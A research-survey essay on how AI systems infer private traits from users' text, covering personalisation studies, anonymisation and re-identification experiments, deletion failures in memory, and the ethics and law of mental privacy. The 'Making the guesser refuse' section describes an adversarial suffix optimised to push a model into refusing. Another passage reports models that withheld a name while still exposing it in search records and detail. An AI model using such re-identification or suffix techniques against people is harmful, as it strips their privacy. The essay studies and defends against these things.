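| Transmission | Nothing remains to share | She approves it for a tool that books a doctor's appointment and refuses it for advertisers |

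The first column shows why banning all inferences from task content would go too far. A chatbot that had to ignore the pressure on Alice couldn't suggest that she take back her offer to work tonight. Participants mostly resisted a lasting profile, but even a ban on only storing such inferences would leave the user model nearly empty, because most of what people type into a chatbot is part of some task. People who like a personalized assistant might not accept that.

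The second column depends on an evidence trace, which links an inference to the words behind it. Without the link to the word "again", Alice would see only a claim about her health and might wonder whether the chatbot had found her medical records. Participants used these links to judge whether the system had invented something or merely misread it, and then to decide what to correct, which they could not have done from a label marking the inference as sensitive.

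Monteiro and colleagues argue that such controls could make a system more useful as well as more private, since many of the inferences that bothered people were also wrong, outdated or drawn from a single remark. This is convincing for correction and expiry, but restricting a true and useful inference will sometimes make the system less helpful, for instance if a travel tool has no record that its user can't climb stairs. The sketches show what people would like, but no participant used the controls or had to give up any help in return, so we can't tell what they would settle for. Whether a company can remove an inference from every place it has been used is a separate technical question.

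### Where people want personalisation

People restrict inferences when a system lets them. In a 2024 study titled *"I know even if you don't tell me"*, Sumit Asthana and three colleagues had people answer questions about themselves in return for personalised recommendations of public art. Participants then learned what an AI had inferred from their answers and decided what the system could use. They set stricter limits on sensitive or incorrect inferences, and on the answers that had led to them. This suggests that an unwelcome inference can lead users to withhold the data behind it too. Refusing was easy, though, because participants risked only poorer art recommendations.

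Wang, Beeghly and colleagues looked at a wider range of uses in *Personalization Double Binds*. They surveyed 1,200 people in the United States, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, White women and White men. Each participant saw 20 of 60 questions that someone might ask a chatbot and said whether the answer should be personalised, meaning based on what the chatbot already knew or had inferred about them.

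| Question or type of question | Wanted personalisation |
| --- | --- |
| What to make for dinner tonight | 66% |
| How to describe one's strengths and weaknesses in an interview | 63% |
| Travel | 57% |
| Relationships | 49% |
| Health | 41% |
| Legal matters | 31% |
| Writing or fixing a short piece of Python code | 21% |

No single default would suit everyone. A third of participants did not want a chatbot to personalise its dinner suggestions, and a fifth wanted it to personalise code. Participants wanted personalisation more for subjective questions (48%) than for objective ones (34%), which makes sense because the answer to an objective question, such as the value of a factorial, is the same for everyone.

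Nearly half of survey respondents wanted personal answers about relationships, yet participants in the chat study wanted to restrict relationships more than any other category. Someone can want advice that fits her marriage and still want nobody else to learn about it. She may also not have considered what data a chatbot would need to give such advice, which the survey did not ask about. A practitioner in Wang and colleagues' design sessions had seen the same oversight in interviews with users, who proposed clever features until they understood that these would need cameras in their homes.

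Limits on inferring race or gender also affect people differently. Black respondents wanted answers to take account of their race for 16.7% of questions, compared with 11.1% for White respondents. They also worried more about stereotypes, scoring 6.4 out of 10 against 3.6. If a chatbot ignores a user's race, its advice may assume she is White, but if it considers her race, it may stereotype her. Wang, Beeghly and colleagues call this a double bind. All four groups were about equally willing to switch on personalisation features, so a company that looked only at people's settings would miss these differences.

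Participants then wrote instructions telling a chatbot when to personalise. The most common request, from 22%, was not to personalise on work topics, but 9% wanted personalisation only for work. One participant in the chat study likewise wanted the system to know who they were "professionally" but to keep out of their personal life. Many instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". Only 34 people wanted personalisation always and only seven wanted it never, so nearly everyone wanted some limit, even if they couldn't describe it.

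### Controls that people don't know about

In a separate field study, the same researchers had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users ask their own accounts 13 set questions in April and May 2025. Of the ChatGPT users, 68% didn't know that ChatGPT kept a list of memories they could read and edit. Among those whose list already had something in it, 55% didn't know. These users can't be said to have accepted the list as a control, because they didn't know it existed. ChatGPT's memory has changed a great deal since then, and awareness may have changed too.

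After looking at their lists, 23% of these users wanted to edit them for privacy reasons and another 36% said they might. Even so, 91% said they would use the feature in future. By the end of the study, after they had seen the chatbot's answers, only 26% wanted to keep personalisation on. The corresponding figures for Gemini, which drew on people's search history, were 92% and 27%.

Wang, Beeghly and colleagues conclude that people learn more from experience than from information. The size of the fall supports this conclusion, but the fall may not be about privacy. The researchers had told everyone to turn personalisation on, and the results were often dull. ChatGPT suggested both Italian and Mexican food to 378 of the 387 people who asked it which cuisines to try. Some people may have decided that the feature had too much information about them, and others that it made too little use of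 that information. Researchers could separate the two groups by asking people for their reasons, which would show how many need limits and how many need a better product.

### Too much, too soon

A proactive assistant can also upset people by acting on a reasonable inference at the wrong moment. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people lost trust in assistants that interrupted at bad times or took too much initiative, and then ignored them or switched them off. A new assistant is especially likely to make these mistakes because it has to start making decisions with little information about its user.

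A simple rule shows why an assistant should be more cautious at the start:

> offer help if p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost

Here p is the probability that the inference is right, the benefit is what the user gains from help based on a correct inference, and the cost is what she loses from a mistaken interruption. The rule is equivalent to p > cost / (benefit + cost). Suppose, using invented values, that the cost to Alice is three times the benefit. Then p must be above 75%, and the assistant's 78% confidence that she feels under pressure is just enough. If the cost is nine times the benefit on the first day, because a mistake may lead her to turn the feature off for good, p must be above 90% and the assistant should stay silent.

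The rule assumes that users welcome help based on a correct inference. If Alice would find a remark about her health intrusive even when it is correct, its benefit is negative, and no level of confidence justifies it. Better accuracy therefore solves only part of the problem.

Xuan and colleagues sort people's preferences about proactive help into five kinds: when to interrupt, which goals matter most, how much the assistant may do alone, how it should phrase things, and how it should adapt to different places and activities. For example, someone might want delivery notices only after 6 p.m. and want to be asked before any purchase over $50. The right time to interrupt can change within a single activity. A cook may not mind being interrupted while washing her hands but dislike it while chopping.

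The researchers had language models play 1,000 invented people, trained a small assistant on their preferences, and then let it adapt to each person's feedback. They scored how often the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched what the person wanted. The score rose from 14% before training to 82% after it, and to about 88% with individual feedback. The low starting score makes the method look more effective than it is, since choosing at random would match half the time. In a test with 34 real people, participants more often preferred the personalised replies and reported more trust and comfort as the assistant adapted. However, they were judging illustrated stories about everyday situations, which is easier to do calmly than being interrupted in the middle of a task.

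The practitioners who worked with Wang and colleagues proposed several limits on timing. In one scenario, a mother shouts "This is why we can't have nice things" after her son breaks her favourite china, and the family's assistant cancels the china her husband has ordered for her birthday. One pair gave the assistant a cool-down timer, so it would wait a few minutes and then ask how things were going. Another pair suggested a quiet chime, which the cook could answer or ignore, for a kitchen robot that interrupts a couple's date. Designers of a trip planner had it suggest new plans instead of booking them.

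Two pairs of practitioners designed a home assistant that turns itself off when it detects that its owner wants to be alone. This limits the assistant's actions more than its monitoring, because it has to monitor the owner to detect that she wants solitude. It would also have to keep monitoring her to detect when she wants it back, unless she switched it on again herself. Another practitioner doubted that people would accept constant observation, because nobody wants to feel they are "living life on film".

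These ideas came from people who build AI products, not from users. A timer or a chime seems likely to be popular because it requires almost nothing of the user. It is much less certain that people would trust an assistant that decides for itself when to stop watching.

### What people say and what they do

People often say they care about privacy and then give up personal data for very little, which researchers call the privacy paradox. *Personalization in Practice*, an earlier version of the paper by Wang, Beeghly and colleagues, reports a test of this. The researchers asked the ChatGPT users in their field study to share their memory lists, and offered a random half of them an extra 40 cents. Among users whose lists weren't empty, 44% of those offered the extra money shared them, compared with 21% of those who weren't. The shared lists included health histories, illegal drug use and details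 about friends and children.

The payment clearly changed people's behaviour, but it doesn't prove that their stated concern was insincere. More than half still refused. Those who agreed gave the data to university researchers for a study, and might have refused an advertiser offering the same amount. Forty cents was two minutes' pay at the study's rate of $12 an hour, so some people may have seen it as fair payment for a small extra task. The researchers doubt that effort explains much, because everyone had to open their list anyway.

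Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, offers another explanation. He used an online field experiment to test whether people disclose information because they give in to temptation or because they respond sensibly to uncertainty, and found that uncertainty about the risk drives the apparent contradiction. Someone offered 40 cents for her memories knows what she will gain but can't estimate the chance that sharing them will harm her. If Cofone is right, sharing data for a small reward doesn't show that a person would accept every later use of it, and clearer information about what a recipient can infer should change what people share.

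Information can also reassure people without protecting them. *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?* cites earlier work in which people who looked at Google's record of their activity became less concerned about the data collection and saw more benefit in it. Its authors had expected dashboards to do the opposite. A company could therefore make people more comfortable by showing them their user model, without changing how it uses that model. So people's comfort ratings after seeing a dashboard are poor evidence that its limits are adequate.

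### The work of giving approval

Even people who want to approve every inference would soon tire of it. In the chat study, software drew 7,395 inferences from 3,746 messages, an average of 411 per participant from no more than 100 recent conversations each. At ten seconds per inference, accepting or rejecting them all would take more than an hour. Separate approval for the provider, advertisers and tools would mean more than 1,200 decisions, and more still if users also had to approve each purpose. Monteiro and colleagues recognise that asking permission for every action may be an unreasonable burden, and leave open how to balance that burden against users' control.

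People who get that many requests will probably start approving them without reading them. A system could ask less often by setting defaults for each category, such as keeping inferences about relationships private unless the user chooses otherwise. These defaults would fit the average ratings in the chat study, but individual ratings within each category varied so much that they would often be wrong.

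Users could instead write their own rules in advance, but the vague instructions in the personalisation survey suggest that many would struggle. *Not My Agent, Not My Boundary?* (2025) explains that people form their boundaries in response to particular situations, so it's unrealistic to expect complete rules beforehand. Alice may never have thought about whether a booking tool should know about her fevers until it asks.

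A mixed approach seems more workable. A system could let low-risk inferences expire unless the user saves them, and ask the user only before sharing one or taking a step that is hard to undo. It would then not ask Alice about the pressure she felt this morning, but would ask her if a tool requested information about her health. Nobody in these studies has tried this for the months needed to learn whether people keep reading the questions.

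Some people would rather have software manage their privacy than do it themselves. *From Fragmentation to Integration* (2026) notes that people struggle to find privacy controls scattered across different apps, and that most controls offer only a choice between sharing and not sharing. When 116 people in the United States ranked possible tools, their favourites were partly or fully autonomous AI agents that would deal with information users had already shared. Such an agent would need its own detailed model of the user. For example, to stop a booking tool from learning about a user's illness, the agent would have to know that the user is ill and would mind the tool knowing.

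## Technical limits on inference and how well they work

The earliest chance to block an inference is before the user sends the message. After that, she depends on the provider and on software she can't inspect.

### Rewriting by hand

Wang, Feamster and two colleagues found that their 240 participants could barely tell what a model might infer from a text. They also tested whether people can prevent an inference once they know about it. Each participant saw four short comments from a set of 32 that language models had written in the style of Reddit posts. Each comment revealed one of eight attributes, such as age or occupation. The researchers told participants which attribute each comment revealed, asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it, and then had a model try to infer the attribute again.

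The rewrites blocked the inference 28% of the time. ChatGPT, given the same information and a simple prompt, succeeded with 50% of the comments. Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details in prompts, succeeded 24% of the time when it replaced details with placeholders and 12% when it replaced them with vaguer wording. Those two figures cover only the 25 comments in which Rescriber found anything to change, so over all 32 its rates were about 19% and 9%. (Its designers built it to remove explicit details, which is an easier job.)

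Participants mostly paraphrased, which often left the clue in place. One comment said that people respected its writer more for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. ChatGPT prevented the inference by removing the mention of driving. But its rewrite of a comment about the ghost in Munich's Residenz palace failed, because it replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls. A participant who wrote about a man haunting a local spot succeeded.

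The researchers also sorted 124 rewrites by tactic. Paraphrasing worked in 37% of cases, cutting words in 63%, and making a detail more general in 67%. Because they chose the sample so that about half the rewrites were successful, these figures are useful only for comparing tactics.

Most rewrites stayed close to the original on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. Successful rewrites were less similar than unsuccessful ones, and participants' rewrites were less similar than the software's. The measure is a poor guide to how useful a rewrite is to the writer. Changing "MBA" to "degree" hides the qualification and hardly alters the sentence, but it would defeat the purpose of a request for advice about an MBA.

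The 28% figure is probably optimistic for everyday use, since people would first have to notice the risk themselves and then hide the same clue in every other message they had sent. However, participants were editing strangers' comments and may have tried less hard than they would with their own.

### Why removing names isn't enough

Commercial anonymisation tools mostly look for recognisable kinds of detail, such as names, addresses and phone numbers. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who wrote about walking over to see "this left shark thing" live after final exams. The left shark was a dancer in the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, which took place in Glendale, Arizona. A reader can therefore work out where the writer lived, although the comment contains no place name for a tool to mask.

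In a test on 426 real Reddit profiles, GPT-4 guessed 86.7% of the labelled attributes correctly from the original comments and 66.3% after Microsoft's Azure tool had masked the comments. The masking also made them hard to read.

### One model guesses, another edits

Staab and colleagues' alternative, adversarial anonymisation, uses a language model's guesses to decide what to change:

> guesses in round i: Aᵢ = G(tᵢ)
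>
> next version of the text: tᵢ₊₁ = E(tᵢ, Aᵢ)

Here G is the model that guesses, E is the model that edits, and tᵢ is the text at the start of round i. Given the shark comment, G might guess "Glendale" and explain why. E might then replace the mention of the shark with "that halftime show". In the next round, G sees only the new version and might still guess that the writer is American. The loop stops when G can no longer guess anything, or after a set number of rounds.

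GPT-4's accuracy fell to 45.3% after three rounds and 41.6% after five. This drop depended on the guesses, since an editor with the same instructions but no guesses did worse after five rounds than the full method did after two.

Fifty people then rated 200 anonymised texts and were willing to post 93% of those from the adversarial method, compared with 37% of Azure's. But the adversarial method lost some of the original meaning, scoring 0.79 out of 1 for preserving it after one round and 0.67 after three.

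An accuracy of 41.6% can overstate how much the text still reveals, because some correct guesses need almost no evidence. Yan and colleagues broke down the results of their own rewriting method by attribute, using a Llama 2 model to guess. Accuracy fell from 74% to 7% for location and from 84% to 15% for place of birth. For gender it fell from 79% to 53%, about the same as a coin toss, so the rewriting had hidden nearly all the evidence of gender. The method failed more clearly on income, where accuracy fell only from 51% to 41%.

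Rewriting also can't remove a hint that comes from the topic itself. Staab and colleagues describe a comment about lipstick in which the editor had deleted every other sign of the writer's sex, and the model still guessed correctly that she was a woman.

### Making the guesser refuse

TRACE, a rewriting method by Yan and colleagues, gives the editor more guidance. It lists the words that a small open model weighs most heavily when it guesses, and explains each guess step by step. In a test on 525 synthetic texts, with GPT-4o guessing and the older GPT-3.5 editing, TRACE cut the guesser's accuracy from 71% to 28%, while ordinary adversarial anonymisation cut it to 39%. But with GPT-4o as the editor, the ordinary method did slightly better (26% against 27%). On a second dataset TRACE was ahead by 5 to 8 points, so the improvement seems real but uneven.

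The second half of their defence leaves the text alone and tries to stop the guessing. In the notation used earlier for a profiler's aim, the person protecting the text looks for the change that will

> minimise E[ Σⱼ ( 1(ŷⱼ = yⱼ) − λ × 1(ŷⱼ = refusal) ) ]

A correct guess adds to the total and a refusal reduces it, and λ sets the weight of a refusal. To get refusals, the software adds a string of characters to the end of the text and changes parts of the string at random, up to 10,000 times. It keeps the changes that make the guessing model more likely to begin its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

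Combined with TRACE, this reduced accuracy on open models from around 50% to below 5%. If the profiler guesses at random whenever the model refuses, accuracy rises to 13–16%. The defense requires access to the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, so Yan and colleagues couldn't use it against GPT-4o or Gemini. A profiler who spots an odd string at the end of a post could presumably also delete it.

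### Keeping what the message needs

Methods that hide every attribute they can find don't suit Alice, whose email has to say that she is ill. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu et al., 2026) presents a method that tries to remove only the evidence a text doesn't need for its purpose. A language model first identifies the purpose, such as sharing information or expressing a feeling. It then lists the clues to each attribute, decides how much of the attribute the purpose justifies revealing, and rewrites the rest. Applied to Alice's request, the method should keep the fever and drop the word "again", which was the main basis for guessing that she had an ongoing health problem.

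That application is an extrapolation, because Shen and colleagues tested the method on Reddit-style texts and not on requests to an assistant. They used two datasets:

| Method | Correct guesses, first dataset | Usefulness | Correct guesses, second dataset | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65% | 1.00 | 61% | 1.00 |
| Azure masking | 41% | 0.83 | 50% | 0.81 |
| Adversarial anonymisation | 37% | 0.79 | 33% | 0.72 |
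| Purpose-based removal | 35% | 0.92 | 41% | 0.92 |

The method's advantage is mostly in usefulness, and on the second dataset it protected people less well than adversarial anonymisation. The usefulness score is also partly based on how many words a text shares with the original, so it favours methods that change little. Azure scored above 0.8 for usefulness even though its readability score was below 0.4. On the first dataset, rewriting did not make guesses about income any less accurate. The method also depends on inferring what the writer is trying to do, which is itself uncertain. Four recent models scored between 0.70 and 0.78 out of 1 for agreement with human labels about the writer's aim.

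### Guessers that can search the web

Hiding a fixed list of attributes doesn't hide who someone is, because an AI agent with web search can identify them from details that no list includes, such as an unusual project. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used 53 real interviews about using AI at work, which Anthropic had published in anonymised form. They chose interviews for which an agent had already found a likely match that they could verify. Their method, AURA, first has a model with web search look for details that could identify the particular person. It then masks those details, writes several sets of safer replacements, and picks the set that reveals least.

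Three models then tried to identify the people from the rewritten interviews. Usefulness here is the share of facts about a person's background that a reader could still recover and pair with what that person said.

| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Masking names and similar details | 26–40 | 96% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 97% |
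| Adversarial anonymisation | 10–12 | 66% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72–76% |

The two single rewrites are closest to what an ordinary user might do when asking a chatbot to anonymise a text. The detailed instruction specified what to keep as well as what to change, and about twice as many people remained identifiable with it as with the other. Someone who asks for a text to be both anonymous and faithful to the original may therefore get much less protection than they expect.

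Protection that works now may also fail against later models, and someone who has posted a carefully edited text usually can't take it back. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) built synthetic interviews around real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew the right answers. They took a sample of 143 interviews whose subjects at least one model had identified, and masked the names. GPT-4.1 Mini, from April 2025, then identified 27% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified up to 79%. Model size may explain some of that gap. *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation* (2025) also found that models trained to reason were better at re-identifying people, particularly when they had background information.

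Another option is to replace true details with plausible false ones. When Wen and Li did this, average accuracy fell from 75% to 34%, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. *SurrogateShield* (2026) compared realistic substitutes with visible placeholders in a trial of 100 queries. A model recovered none of the original details hidden by substitutes and 1.5% of those hidden by placeholders, a small difference. False details can also cause harm, because a chatbot may give advice suited to someone else and a profiler may link the text to the wrong person.

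### Telling the model not to

Once a message has reached the assistant, the simplest limit is an instruction. Wen and Li added a standing instruction not to identify anyone, while the task still asked the model to name the speaker. Average accuracy fell from 75% to 22%, a larger drop than any of their changes to the text produced. The effect varied widely between models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the most thorough setting of GPT-5.6 Terra named nobody correctly, while Gemini 3.7 Flash still identified half the people, and Llama 4 Maverick was slightly more accurate with the instruction than without it.

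The instruction limited what the models wrote much more than what they found. In 37% of the runs where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figure was 62%. Anyone with access to the search records from those runs could read the name there. Of the answers that withheld the name, 58% still described the person in some detail. One described a research fellow in biochemical engineering and named two institutions, which would be enough for a reader to look the person up. Like the imagined password for a brain implant, the instruction holds back the output of a system that has often already worked out the answer.

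The assistants that booked hotels and dinners in the InferPriv test were under no such pressure, yet they kept giving hints after an instruction to protect privacy. An instruction might therefore work no better for an assistant helping Alice with an email, even though that assistant wouldn't be under pressure to expose her.

### What providers promise

Developers can also train a model to avoid sensitive subjects. OpenAI once said it had done this for ChatGPT's memory, and Google has a similar aim for Gemini. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found health data among ChatGPT's memories, so the training sometimes failed. The training may still have kept out many more such entries, but nobody can tell, because there was no untrained version to compare.

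These promises cover the companies' own assistants. Other developers can build apps on the same models, and Radway and colleagues found that the rules for those apps barely address inference. Apple's policy for the model built into its devices doesn't explicitly forbid using it to extract private information about people. Google's policy forbids handling personal data without legally required consent, but an app like Priva-See has that consent because the user tapped "Allow". Radway and colleagues want providers to ban invasive inferences explicitly. They also want phones to ask separately for permission to read data and to draw sensitive conclusions from it.

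The separate question seems worth trying, since the study's participants became less willing to share data once they saw what the app could infer. A ban would be harder to enforce. Google says it can't determine for developers how they handle user data, so it relies on what they declare. A company could also run an open model on its own servers, as Priva-See did.

### Showing the evidence and staying on the device

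An evidence trace helps users correct false inferences but is much less useful for removing true ones. When Khan and colleagues deleted every post their system had cited for a correct guess, the system could usually make the same guess from the remaining posts. A model also writes the explanation attached to an inference, and that explanation may not match what produced the guess. Chen and colleagues' dashboard avoided this problem by changing the model's internal estimate directly, but this requires access to the model's activations.

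Processing data on the user's own device keeps the provider from seeing it in raw form. This works fairly well for cleaning up text before sending it. In tests by Staab and colleagues, the open model Llama 3.1 70B was almost as good as GPT-4 at adversarial anonymisation, though it is too large for a phone or an ordinary laptop. Li and colleagues got similar protection from smaller open models from Alibaba.

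How well on-device processing protects against inference depends on what the device sends out afterwards. An app could run a model on someone's phone, work out from her calendar that she is pregnant, and upload only that conclusion. Her photos and appointments would stay private, but the company would still learn about the pregnancy, which she wanted to keep from it.

### What deletion leaves behind

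Deleting a message doesn't necessarily delete what a system has derived from it. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving invented secrets to an AI agent that keeps a memory and derives summaries from it, then deleting the original records. A single question still recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. It never did so with a matching agent that hadn't seen the secret, so lucky guessing can't explain the result. In another version, no complete copy of the secret survived, only separately stored parts and a public rule for combining them. Three small open models reconstructed the secret in 62% to 99% of those cases.

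*MemCut* (2026) examines facts that can be inferred by combining several memories. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to forget who employs her. The assistant may still have one note saying that she reports to Priya and another saying that Priya runs the accounts department at a certain firm. Chains like this were the easiest kind of derived fact to recover after deletion in 12 of 16 set-ups. One likely reason is that the remaining notes share no wording with the request, so a search for notes to delete misses them.

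Commercial products have the same weakness. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) demonstrates that asking ChatGPT to forget something doesn't remove it. In Microsoft's Copilot, deleting a saved memory and asking the assistant to forget it left the information in the original chat. Deleting a single prompt isn't enough either, because later replies may repeat or depend on its contents. These demonstrations don't show how often deletion fails.

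None of these tests used guesses about a real person's feelings or plans, but an inference stored in a summary is the kind of derived record that survived deletion. If Alice deletes her email, "possible ongoing health problem" could remain in her user model. Expiry has the same weakness because it is deletion on a timer. It is weaker still in the general user model of Shaikh and colleagues, where old statements lose influence but stay in storage.

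Even if the system perfectly deletes a conclusion about Alice's health, it could draw the same one the next time she mentions a fever. To prevent that, it would have to keep a rule against making inferences about her health, and anyone who read the rule would learn that she wants to keep her health private.

### Predicting what a person would allow

If people can't write down their own limits, software might learn them from past decisions. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected data to test this in *CIDER*. They showed 169 participants fictional situations in which someone shares private information, such as a coach telling a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. Each situation came with nine versions of what the person might say, combining three levels of detail with three levels of identifiability. Participants said yes or no to each version, which produced 1,650 sets of nine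 answers.

People accepted 74% of the vaguest, anonymous versions and 29% of the most detailed ones that named someone. Overall they accepted almost exactly half, so random guessing would predict about 50% of the answers correctly.

Twelve language models predicted a person's answers in a new situation. GPT-5.4, the most accurate, was right 61.9% of the time without any information about the person and 72.5% of the time when given their answers in six other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 60.6% to 72.0%.

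Past answers clearly help, but more than a quarter of the best model's predictions were still wrong. A fixed rule that ignores individual differences would do about as well on the two extreme versions. Always predicting "yes" for the vaguest one would be right 74% of the time, and always predicting "no" for the most detailed one 71%. (The models' averages also include the seven versions in between, where people's answers are probably harder to predict.)

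Wrongly disclosing something is worse than wrongly withholding it, because the user can usually share it later but can't undo a disclosure. Guo and colleagues examined 433 cases in which a model got all nine answers wrong. In 261 of them, the model predicted "no" every time for someone who always said yes, and in 64 it predicted "yes" every time for someone who always said no. Some of the dangerous errors, in which a model wrongly predicted "yes", came from assuming that people are happy to share anything about themselves. Others came from simple rules a model had inferred from past answers, such as "this user trusts close friends with any subject".

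A safeguard like this has to make an inference of its own to limit other inferences. Guo and colleagues describe the task as estimating a hidden privacy preference from a person's choices. In one case, GPT-5.4 concluded that a user was generally relaxed about sharing other people's information but became strict where a professional had a duty of confidentiality. The user had never stated those values. A more detailed inferred preference could reveal more than the data it protects. If an assistant has learned that Alice will discuss any illness with her manager except one, anyone who reads its record of her preferences can learn which illness she treats as private.

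Keeping the record on the user's own device would reduce this risk but make inferences somewhat less accurate. The most accurate models run on companies' servers, so using them usually means sending those companies a history of what the user wants to hide. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B, which could run on a good laptop, reached 65% accuracy when given five past situations to learn from. GPT-5.4 reached 72% with the same history, but slightly less than 65% without it. A small local model with the user's history may therefore be a reasonable substitute for a large model without it, especially if the small model checks with the user when its inference is uncertain.

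The study covers what people tell each other in situations that participants imagined during a single session. It doesn't show whether a model could predict which conclusions someone would allow an assistant to draw, or how soon such predictions would become outdated.

### Why differential privacy doesn't solve the problem

Differential privacy is the best-known mathematical guarantee in this field, and companies use it when they collect or publish statistics about their users. It limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. A procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

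> P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε means stronger protection. Suppose a provider publishes how many people asked its chatbot about sick leave last week, after adding random noise to the count. If ε is 0.5, the noise typically shifts the count by about two, which hardly matters when several thousand people asked. Any published figure is then at most 1.65 times as likely with Alice in the data as without her, so it reveals little about whether she asked.

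When a chatbot draws a conclusion about Alice from her own messages, the dataset contains only her record, so other people's data can't mask it, and the useful result depends entirely on that record. Under a strict privacy guarantee, the chatbot's reply to her request for a sick-leave email would have to be nearly as likely if she had asked for a lasagne recipe instead. The chatbot would learn nothing about her, so it couldn't help her.

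Li and colleagues used the same 53 interviews to test a milder form that adds randomness to a text word by word. At the strictest setting, with ε at 10 for each word, the attackers identified nobody, but the text lost all its useful content. At the loosest setting, with ε at 140, the text kept 59% of its usefulness and the attackers identified between 4 and 10 people. Even the strictest setting gives only a weak formal guarantee, because its bound is a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and applies separately to each word. AURA offers no formal guarantee, but it kept more of the content and generally left fewer people identifiable.

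Developers can apply differential privacy while training a model. This makes it hard to tell whether a particular person's chats were in the training data, which helps protect against the model repeating what it has memorised. Differential privacy is meant to preserve general patterns, such as that people with recurring fevers often have a lasting illness. The model can then apply that pattern to anyone who mentions a fever, including people whose data it never saw.

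## Mental privacy as a right and in law

Technical limits can't reliably stop a chatbot's provider from concluding that Alice may have an ongoing health problem. Whether the provider is entitled to draw that conclusion is a question of ethics and law. If the conclusion is correct and nobody outside the company sees it, her grounds for complaint aren't obvious.

### Can a correct inference wrong someone?

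Suppose a woman plans to leave her husband and has written this only in her diary. One neighbour reads the diary while watering her plants and tells nobody. Another infers the plan from the flattened boxes and estate agents' letters in her recycling. She never learns that either knows. Most people would probably still say that the first neighbour wronged her, so privacy must protect against more than leaks. Fewer would say that the second neighbour wronged her.

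In 1975, the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that nobody has a right that others not know a given fact about them. People have rights only against certain ways of finding out, such as opening a diary. On this view, an inference from evidence that someone gave away freely doesn't wrong that person, however private the conclusion. Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson disagreed in 2019, arguing that people who make information public can keep a right to privacy over what others infer from it, because they never meant to reveal the inferred facts.

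Their view is more plausible if we consider a third neighbour, who spends a year recording when the woman's lights go on and which parcels arrive, then uses software to work out what she is hiding. He uses only what anyone could see from the street, yet he seems closer to the diary reader than to the neighbour who noticed the boxes. Deliberately trying to uncover something a person wants to hide seems wrong even without trespass. A company that searches its users' chats for signs of pregnancy is more like this third neighbour, whereas a chatbot that guesses at Alice's health while drafting her email is more like the one who noticed the boxes.

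All three neighbours are people, and it may matter whether anyone knows the secret. Register, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy and Human-AI Relationships*, distinguish weak access, in which a person or system acquires someone's information, from strong access, in which another mind perceives or understands it. Some philosophers think only strong access can matter for its own sake. If software isn't capable of strong access, an unread inference on a server affects Alice only through what it makes possible, such as an employee reading it or an algorithm refusing her a mortgage without anyone reading it. Register and colleagues leave open whether AI agents could have strong access. The argument that a secret inference in itself wrongs someone is therefore much stronger when a person reads it.

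### What a right to mental privacy might protect

One account treats privacy as control, which the American scholar Alan Westin described in 1967 as people's claim to decide when, how and to what extent others learn about them. Control matters partly because people present themselves differently to a boss, a friend and a doctor, and can't do so if everyone knows everything about them. Germany's Constitutional Court used similar reasoning in 1983 when it struck down parts of a census law. It held that people who can't tell what others know about them may stop acting freely, and that no data was too trivial to matter once computers could process it.

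Inference is a problem for the control account of privacy. Alice could decide whether to mention her fever, but she could never control what her manager inferred from it. The American legal scholar Daniel Solove thinks that AI has made control through consent meaningless. In *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (2026), he describes how the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. The shoppers had agreed, at most, to reveal what they bought. Better notices might help a little, but people would still struggle to foresee what their data reveals. The control account explains what Alice loses but offers little remedy.

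Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a new human right to mental privacy in 2017, along with rights to cognitive liberty, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Mental privacy would protect people from others collecting and using information from their brains without consent. They argued that existing privacy rights mostly protect information people have already expressed or recorded, whereas a brain recording can capture information before a person expresses it. A person wearing electrodes can't filter the signal the way a speaker can leave something out. For example, a woman whose implant revealed the directions she was silently rehearsing had no chance to decide whether to share them.

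This reasoning is convincing for implants but covers only part of the problem. Alice chose every word she typed, and the system drew its conclusion afterwards. Solove (2026) argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* that protecting neural data is necessary but far from sufficient, because other data reveals so much about mental activity. The experiments support him, since for now a person's chats reveal much more than an EEG headset, which recognizes silent speech only slightly better than chance.

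Human rights law already protects inner thought more strongly than it protects privacy. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, states may sometimes restrict how people act on their beliefs, but they may never restrict thought, even in an emergency. The UN committee that monitors the treaty stated in 1993 that nobody can be made to reveal their thoughts. The European Court of Human Rights extended this idea to inference in 2008, in the case of a Greek lawyer who could avoid a religious oath only by disclosing that he wasn't an Orthodox Christian. The court held that a state may not oblige people to act in a way that lets others infer what they believe.

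However, nobody forced Alice to supply evidence, and these treaties bind companies only indirectly. An absolute right also has to be narrow, because if every inference about a thought violated it, a judge would violate it by deciding whether a defendant had intended to kill. The right fits an employer who makes staff wear brain sensors much better than it fits a chatbot that infers its user is worried.

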